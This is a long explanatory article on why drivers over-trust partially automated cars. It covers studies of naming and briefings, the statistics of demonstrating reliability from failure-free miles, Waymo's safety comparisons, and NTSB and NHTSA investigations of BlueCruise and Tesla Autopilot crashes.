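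But wrong beliefs are only part of the explanation. People who answered the survey about Autopilot mostly agreed that they had to monitor it, with an average score of 3.87 out of 5. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Some had found the hands-on-wheel check easy to get around and knowingly broke the rules. Others used the system in unsafe situations because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. A clearer manual would help only the users who were inexperienced or unsure, and interviews cannot show how large each group is.

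### Names and marketing

A system's name can mislead drivers before they have even sat in the car. In 2019 IIHS published a survey of just over 2,000 US drivers who heard the names of Level 2 systems without being told which company made them. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with about a third or less for each of the other four names, which included "ProPilot Assist" and "Driving Assistant Plus". About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, twice the share for the others.

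Cadillac's "Super Cruise" was the only one of the five systems in the survey that allowed hands-free driving, yet more people thought that Tesla's Autopilot allowed it. Many drivers evidently do not understand "autopilot" to mean a system that needs supervision, although a defender of Tesla's choice could point out that an aircraft's autopilot needs a pilot to supervise it. The survey measured first impressions, though, and owners have other information, including the car's warnings.

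In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and with advertising that described trips needing no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing had been deceptive, but delayed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to give the company time to change its wording. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

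This case settled what Tesla may tell customers in California. It did not have to establish how many drivers had looked away from the road because of a name, which is much harder to measure. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that "autonowashing", Dixon's term for presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is, encourages over-trust. The survey makes the first step of that argument credible, since names change what people expect. It is less certain whether drivers still act on that expectation after months with the car.

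### A five-minute briefing and a short drive

If misleading words can raise trust, accurate ones might correct it. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers tested this in the Japan Automobile Research Institute's driving simulator with 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. Each driver heard a briefing of about five minutes. Twenty heard the minimum that a manual might contain. Fifteen learned how the system works, including what its cameras detect and why bad weather impairs them. The other 20 learned mainly where the system's limits lie and when they might have to take over.

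The drivers then took a short practice drive and a 15-minute automated drive at about 80 km/h. At the end, the car in front braked harder than the automation could, and an alert signalled the driver to take over. Drivers rated their trust four times on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average trust when asked | Minimal briefing | How it works | Where its limits lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
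| After the briefing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| After the practice drive | 68.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| After the main drive and takeover | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |

Trust rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Most of the rise came during a practice drive on a straight road where nothing went wrong, which is very little evidence of reliability. The group told the most about the system's limits ended with the highest average trust, although that may be chance. The emergency did little to lower trust, perhaps because the system had given its warning as promised.

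The briefings did affect some behaviour. Drivers who had learned how the system works looked at its display for longer, and their median time to take over was 2.1 seconds, against 2.8 seconds for those who had learned about its limits. At 80 km/h, the difference is about 14 metres. But the drivers who had learned how the system works were not significantly faster than the minimal group. The researchers suggest that drivers who had heard about rain and fog may have waited for them, and the simulated drive had neither.

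Drivers whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering, which they estimated afterwards from memory, but the correlation was weak (0.30) and does not show which caused which. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the briefings. The comparison of takeover times also calls for some caution, because the published results list 21 times for a group of 20. Every driver had the same exposure to the system, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using it from the effect of being asked about trust again.

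Still, the pattern matches the Department for Transport review, in which familiarity generally went with higher trust, and the month-long trials in which Reagan and colleagues saw many drivers become less attentive. Five minutes of talk seems to do little to offset the trust drivers gain when a car keeps working.

### Does being on sale count as proof?

One hypothesis is that drivers also trust partial automation because they assume a carmaker could not sell a system that steers at 70 mph unless some authority had tested it. This assumption would be natural, because it is roughly correct for many things they buy.

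The Japanese ratings are compatible with this explanation. Drivers who had never used the system, and had heard no details about it, rated their trust in it between 50 and 60 out of 100 on average. That trust could reflect faith in regulators, in Japanese carmakers or in the institute running the experiment. The ratings could also mean very little, since people often choose a mark near the middle of a scale when they don't know. A better test would be to ask buyers who they think has checked the system and what the check covered, then tell some of them the true answer and see whether they supervise the car differently.

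If drivers do make this assumption, they may overestimate how much anyone knows about the system. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study of 26 safety drivers, people employed to supervise automated vehicles, who had learned to steer or brake early to compensate for the software's weaknesses. They also cite Stilgoe's point that such workarounds can hide design flaws from makers and regulators. A good safety record may therefore depend partly on the people supervising the software, and a new owner who relaxes because of that record would remove some of the supervision that produced it.

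### When trusting without checking is reasonable

Nobody can check everything they depend on. An airline pilot does not take the altimeter apart before a flight, because a technician has tested it and signed a record. Her trust is reasonable because someone competent has checked the instrument for the way she uses it, and she has good reason to believe that they did. The same is true of a crew that obeys a terrain warning at night without first confirming it. The system exists for situations like this, when the crew has no time to investigate.

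Trust becomes an error when the check the operator relies on does not exist or covers something else. If a carmaker has tested its lane-keeping thoroughly, a driver can reasonably rely on those tests when she decides to switch it on. But she still has to watch for stationary vehicles, because under Level 2 the maker leaves that job to her. If a misleading name or advertisement persuaded her otherwise, she is still wrong about the car, but much of the blame belongs to the seller.

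The same behaviour can therefore be sensible in one job and dangerous in another. Suppose a foundry has measured how often its camera system misses cracks in its castings, judged that rate acceptable, and told an inspector to examine only the castings the system flags. She is doing her job properly when she lets the others pass. If the foundry has instead told her to examine every casting, with the camera as a backup, and she lets unflagged castings pass unexamined because the system is usually right, she is over-relying on it.

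## How much failure-free use does it take to show that a system is reliable?

Before a foundry tells an inspector to rely on its camera, it has to measure how often the camera misses a crack. Suppose the foundry tests the camera on 300 castings with known cracks, and the camera flags them all. If the camera missed 1% of cracks, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the foundry can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%. It cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a camera with that rate would still flag all 300 about 22% of the time.

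### The rule of three

The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If a system fails each of *n* independent trials with probability *p*, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure. The probability that the system's failure rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the system beforehand.

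A driver might cover 120,000 miles with partial automation and never see it make a dangerous mistake. If each mile counts as a trial, she can exclude only failure rates above about one per 40,000 miles. At 12,000 miles a year, the system could still make a dangerous mistake about every three years.

Most people decide whether a system is reliable after much less use than it takes to show it. If a system fails once per 1,000 hours on average, an operator who uses it for 100 hours has a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of seeing no failure. The chance is 99% for a system ten times as reliable and 37% for one ten times less reliable. A first 100 hours without failure is therefore some evidence against the least reliable of the three systems, but it hardly helps to tell the other two apart.

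### Matching a human driver

Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers takes a lot of driving, because human drivers cover so many miles for each death. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

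That is the best case. If the cars have some fatal crashes, testers would have to drive them much farther to see enough crashes to estimate a rate.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
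| The cars' true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the cars are in fact 20% better (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Smaller improvements take more miles to confirm, and cars only 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion.

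The death rate for human drivers also changes during such a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because people were driving better-designed vehicles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. A large fleet could, however, drive the distances needed to assess rates of injuries and minor crashes.

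### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

In civil aviation, the usual target for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that a system at exactly that level would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft.

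Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result using a different method. They showed that if a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, she can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failure. She would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds on a billion more.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a useful estimate.

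Finding and fixing faults during the test brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In the test records of one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement of six experimental programs to the aviation target and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

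Littlewood and Strigini claimed only that nobody could know in advance that they had built such a reliable system, not that building one was impossible. For this reason, certification guidance for airborne software set no numerical reliability requirement for software and relied on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a similar concession in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems. Engineers can also design the plant so that it does not need near-perfect software. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection systems had to provide any further reliability the plant needed.

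### What the sums take for granted

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, test conditions that represent later use, and a system that stays the same. They are optimistic if any of these assumptions is false.

A constant rate means that each mile is as risky as the next and that what happens in one mile does not affect another. A commuter who drives the same 20 miles of motorway 6,000 times covers 120,000 miles, but she has largely repeated one test. She may also have met few of the hazards that matter. If she came up behind 30 stopped vehicles and the car braked for every one, then by the rule of three she can rule out only a miss rate above about one in ten.

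Unrepresentative conditions are harder to correct for. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry, and if it holds, that is good evidence that it will hold in normal use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually has no equivalent of the heavier load, because particular combinations of inputs cause its failures. They also knew of no way to measure how much more demanding one environment is than another, so testers could not convert a record from one into a prediction for the other. A car's failure-free summer in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform in a Boston winter, even if the summer included heavy traffic.

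Software updates undermine the evidence most often. Modern cars can receive new software many times during the 12.5 years that Kalra and Paddock's smallest fatality test would take. Each update may repair one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini stressed that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. The problem is worse for a learned component, because retraining can have unintended side effects. If the driver with 120,000 failure-free miles receives a retrained network overnight, she has no miles with the new version. The value of her old record as evidence depends on how sure anyone can be that the update made nothing worse.

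### Why supervised miles measure something else

If someone is supervising the car, a trip without a crash may mean either that the system made no dangerous mistake or that the driver corrected one in time. The crash record therefore includes only the mistakes that the driver failed to correct. Suppose test drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes. If the car and its drivers together match the human fatality rate, the car on its own would be about 100 times as dangerous as a human driver.

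Private owners face the same problem when they judge their own cars. A driver who brakes early because she thinks the car is approaching a lorry too fast never learns whether the car would have braked on its own. Her crash-free record is partly the result of corrections she made without thinking about them.

Developers can recover part of the missing information by analysing each takeover afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed, as Kalra and Paddock describe, although the judgement is only as good as the analysis. Simply counting takeovers is less informative. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety claims on a downward trend in takeovers. A falling count could mean that the software is improving, but it could also mean that the test drivers have come to trust it and no longer take over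 in situations where they once would have.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies when miles driven without a death are the only evidence. Strigini made this point in defence of their result in an email that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A manufacturer normally has other evidence too. It may have verified a simple backup system that can stop the car, or run many simulated tests.

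Bayesian statistics is the usual way to combine such knowledge with test results. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior), then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But when failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues extended to driverless cars, requires much less of the assessor. She states only a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious design goal, a failure rate of at most ε per mile. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After *n* miles without a failure, her confidence that the failure rate is no worse than some less demanding level *p* is at least approximately

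θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In the least favourable case, the car either just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is just worse than the level *p* she wants to claim. Each mile without a failure counts slightly against the second possibility, because the worse car would have been more likely to fail by then.

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human fatality rate and ε to one hundredth of that rate, the goal. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, well above their figure. The advantage also disappears if people die during the test. In an example with 43 deaths, the method required about 79 billion miles to support a claim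 that required 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach.

The saving therefore depends on whether 90% confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a development method will succeed again as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if it has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects and nothing else is known about it. A maker would therefore need eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. Success here means a fatality rate of about one per 9 billion miles, which no maker could have confirmed for even one car by driving it. The confidence would have to come mainly from the car's design and verification, so an assessor should examine those most closely.

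The same method gives a rough estimate of how much more driving is needed after an update or a move to a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that it met the goal. If she is certain that a new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and she needs no more. If she is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test. This is because she began the original test 90% confident that the car met a very demanding goal, whereas she knows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

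The distance required is more manageable for less dangerous machines. To show that a farm or factory vehicle fails no more than once per 1,000 miles, the rule of three requires about 3,000 miles without a failure. If assessors are already 90% confident before testing that the vehicle fails no more than once per 10,000 miles, the method of Zhao and colleagues requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

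### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the most evidence from vehicles without a supervising driver. The company counts only "rider-only" miles, driven with nobody at the wheel, so a driver's corrections can't hide the system's errors. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, published by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts that reduction at 96%. Waymo has since published figures for more than 270 million miles up to the end of June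 2026, but they come from its own analysis.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% for crashes reported to the police, 80% for crashes with any reported injury |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% for property damage, 92% for bodily injury |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% for suspected serious injuries |
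| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | 82% for crashes with any injury, 95% for serious injury or worse |

The percentages for serious injuries are based on few crashes. In the data up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes compared with about 50 expected from the benchmark. If such crashes occur independently, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. A rough 95% interval for the reduction is therefore 82% to 99%, assuming the benchmark is exactly right. For crashes with any injury, the June figures imply about 185 compared with an expected 1,026, and the same calculation gives 79% to 85%. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain either result.

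An error in the benchmark is a more serious possibility. Human drivers do not report every crash or injury, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes the taxis look better. The average driver is also a fairly lenient standard. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, so a sober, attentive driver has a better record than the benchmark. The age of the cars could matter too, but the insurance study, as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), suggests that it made little difference. Waymo's reduction in bodily injury claims was 92% compared with all human drivers and 90% compared with only human-driven cars of the latest generation.

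Outsiders also depend on Waymo for the number of miles driven, and Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in reports that all operators of driverless cars must file with the US road-safety regulator. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, which fits the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found. However, shares do not show how many crashes occurred per mile, so the comparison supports the pattern of those reductions but not their size.

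Only an implausibly large error in the benchmark could account for an 80% reduction in injury crashes, so there is strong evidence that these taxis injure fewer people in their present cities. The same data provide little evidence about other makers' systems, and none about how safely a private driver supervises partial automation.

The record is still too short to judge reliability by deaths alone. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach the threshold set by the rule of three. That national rate includes motorways and motorcycles, and the right rate for city taxis may be lower, which would mean the test needs more miles.

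The total also combines different cities and, presumably, many versions of the software. Atlanta contributed only 5.4 million miles up to March 2026. At the fleet's average benchmark, human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash in that distance, so having none there would prove very little. The whole fleet now adds about 50 million miles every three months. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 11 serious-injury crashes but only about half a death. If Waymo replaced its software every quarter, it could tell fairly soon whether a new version caused serious injuries as often as human drivers do, but it would replace that version long before it could tell whether the same was true of deaths.

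## What have crashes of supervised automated cars shown?

Cars that a driver must supervise have no record comparable to Waymo's, so much of the evidence about how they fail comes from investigations of individual crashes. The NTSB's report on Ford's BlueCruise is the most detailed recent example. It covers two crashes, eight days apart in early 2024, that killed three people. In each, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night.

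### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

A Ford with its BlueCruise driver-assistance system on hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. Its 44-year-old driver had bought it new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was about half an hour into a drive home from San Antonio to Houston, following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen.

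The NTSB found that the road was straight, dry and lit, and that the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had come up behind the Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier and avoided it with a quick lane change. Her car had no cruise control, so she was controlling her speed manually.

The Ford had alerted its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the impact. During the last five seconds he looked mostly at the screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The report puts his total time looking at the road in those five seconds at 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. His last glance lasted 0.2 seconds. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

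Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. The module that should have saved the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it and the software disregarded it.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which it attributed to over-reliance on BlueCruise. It named two contributing factors: the car could not detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda may have been in the lane because its driver was drunk, with a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit.

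### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. a 23-year-old woman was travelling in a Ford at 72.4 mph through motorway roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, killing the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

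This time the car saved two seconds of sensor data. At first it was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. Then it recorded no vehicle ahead for about a second. At 0.4 seconds before impact, with the Elantra 49 feet away, the software registered a stationary vehicle with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and it brakes only at 5. The camera had reported no threat, so the investigators think only the radar had picked up the Elantra. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded.

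The driver was facing the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, and Ford's attention monitor classified her as attentive. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel, where the monitor could not distinguish looking at it from looking at the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a laboratory also found cannabis in her blood. She told police the car had been in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

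According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her distraction, which stemmed from over-relying on BlueCruise and misusing it. Her speed and Ford's failure to link its speed-limiting function properly to the automation also contributed.

It is hard to say how much over-reliance contributed to this crash. More than 12,000 people died in US crashes involving a drunk driver in 2023, and a driver at twice the legal alcohol limit and 27 mph over the speed limit might have hit the Elantra in any car. The NTSB inferred over-reliance because the car had earlier alerted her for looking away and she seems to have held her phone in a way meant to avoid another alert. That is plausible, but its investigators could not interview her or examine the phone. The NTSB also concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played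 no part in either crash, although its investigators could not establish how much experience she had with the car. The San Antonio crash is better evidence about automation, because police found no sign that the driver had been drinking.

### What Ford's design allowed

If no traffic blocked the view, the Elantra would have been visible for about 5 seconds at 71 mph and nearly 8 seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB also concluded that the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph, which is closer to the speeds at which the car had done well in tests.

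The car was fitted with Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which detects speed-limit signs and adjusts the speed. It could have slowed the car, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. The Philadelphia driver almost certainly had it off, because it allows at most 20 mph over the limit and she was going faster than that. Even with it on, she could have driven through the roadworks at 65 mph. BlueCruise also stayed available hands-free in the roadworks because the lanes were still wide enough, and it did not require extra attention from her there.

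Drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking and still use Ford's BlueCruise. The NTSB (2026) criticised this, but neither driver had switched the braking off, so this did not cause either crash. The board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to tighten the speed tolerance.

Better automatic braking might have saved the Honda driver even with nobody watching the road. A US standard that most new cars must meet by September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 62 mph. Above that speed, up to 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent a crash. A car needs about 146 feet to stop from 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it began braking that far away. In a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury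 in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

### The crashes before BlueCruise

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about four earlier crashes, all involving Tesla's Autopilot. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned across the path of a Model S. The car went under the trailer, and the car's driver died. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, it detected force from his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

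A nearly identical crash happened at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. A Model 3 hit a crossing lorry at about 69 mph, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier and then apparently taken his hands off the wheel. The NTSB again blamed the lorry driver and the car driver's over-reliance on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla for letting Autopilot run on a road with cross traffic, which it was not designed for.

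In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following a large vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. With the lane apparently clear, the car sped up and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The driver had been eating a bagel, with a hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel, and did not see the fire engine, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). Nobody was hurt. Levin and Beene (2019) reported that the board blamed the driver's inattention and over-reliance, and in part Tesla's design.

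Two months later in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit, where it hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* cites the system's limitations, the driver's distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his attention.

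In the fifth case, in March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Uber's experimental software was meant to do all the driving. The operator, an Uber employee who was at the wheel to step in, had been watching a television programme on her phone. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency.

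### How firmly do the crashes establish over-reliance?

The NTSB has found over-reliance in every partial-automation crash it has investigated. In several, however, investigators inferred inattention from the driver's failure to react to a hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. By that reasoning, almost any crash would count as over-reliance if the system was on and the driver did not react to a clearly visible hazard.

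Attentive drivers also miss things, especially things they do not expect. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched clips of road scenes that lasted a fraction of a second. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they failed to detect sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A stopped car on a fast, nearly empty motorway is similarly rare, although the San Antonio driver had 12 seconds to notice it.

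Camera or phone records make the finding much firmer in San Antonio, Mountain View and Tempe, but they don't show why the operators were distracted. People also read navigation screens while steering by hand. In a simulator experiment on manual driving that the NTSB cites, drivers whose glances inside the car lasted more than 1.6 seconds took about 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those whose glances lasted less than 1.1 seconds took about 1.5 seconds and did not crash. Glances like those in San Antonio could therefore be dangerous even without automation.

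Researchers have to compare the same people with and without automation to show that it encourages such glances. Reagan and colleagues did this in month-long trials, and their results make the NTSB's reading of these crashes more credible than the crashes alone would.

### Tesla's recall and the inquiries into Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened its first inquiry into Autopilot after the Williston crash. The inquiry covered 43,781 cars and closed in January 2017 without a recall. NHTSA opened another in 2021, after several Teslas ran into parked emergency vehicles.

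In December 2023, that inquiry led to a recall of about two million cars, nearly every Tesla then on US roads. NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

When NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten. At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the recall update had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

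Two later inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also works on city streets but is still partial automation. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining reports that cars using it had broken traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. The inquiry started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes, and covered about 2.9 million cars.

The other inquiry concerns whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it responds properly. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, covering about 3.2 million cars. Neither step means that NHTSA has found a defect.

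The reports about red lights, unlike most of the motorway crashes, raise the possibility that a driver can be watching the road, see the light and still wait too long because she expects the car to stop. The NTSB cites research in which drivers detected a hazard and still left the response to the automation. Putting a phone away would not prevent this kind of delay, because the driver is already watching the road.

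### Why a list of crashes gives no rate

None of these investigations shows how often supervised automation kills people, because that also depends on how far people drive with it on. If Ford owners had driven 100 million miles with BlueCruise on by the time of the Philadelphia crash, three deaths would mean a death rate per mile nearly three times the 2013 US average for all driving. If they had driven a billion miles, the rate would be less than a third of that average.

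In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on. NHTSA has not done so. Manufacturers do have to report certain crashes, but without mileage these counts can't be converted into crash rates. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes with partial automation and Ford reported 35. Part of the gap arises because Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of most crashes, while Ford's do not.

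Investigators also choose unusual and severe cases, and they rarely hear about trips on which the system braked for a car the driver had missed. Any estimate of the system's overall effect should include those trips. A regulator would need a crash rate to decide whether partial automation should be on the road at all, but some decisions do not require one. Limiting BlueCruise's speed in roadworks makes sense whether such crashes happen once a year or once a decade, because it delays drivers very little.

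### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2025, and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles, which would make driving with Autopilot about nine times as safe as the US average.

Most Autopilot miles are on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone. For example, cars might crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, with or without automation. If 90% of automated miles but only 20% of manual miles were on motorways, there would be one crash per 3.1 million automated miles and one per 1.2 million manual miles. The crash rate with automation would be 62% lower solely because of where the miles were driven.

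The mix of roads in this example would explain only part of Tesla's gap, but the groups being compared differ in other ways too. Tesla counts mainly crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas the national average includes many milder ones. Its cars are newer than average, and drivers probably avoid using Autopilot in the hardest conditions. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages, Autopilot's advantage over Teslas driven without it disappeared. Tesla's newer figures for Full Self-Driving separate motorways from other roads, which answers the objection about road types, but outsiders still cannot check the underlying data.

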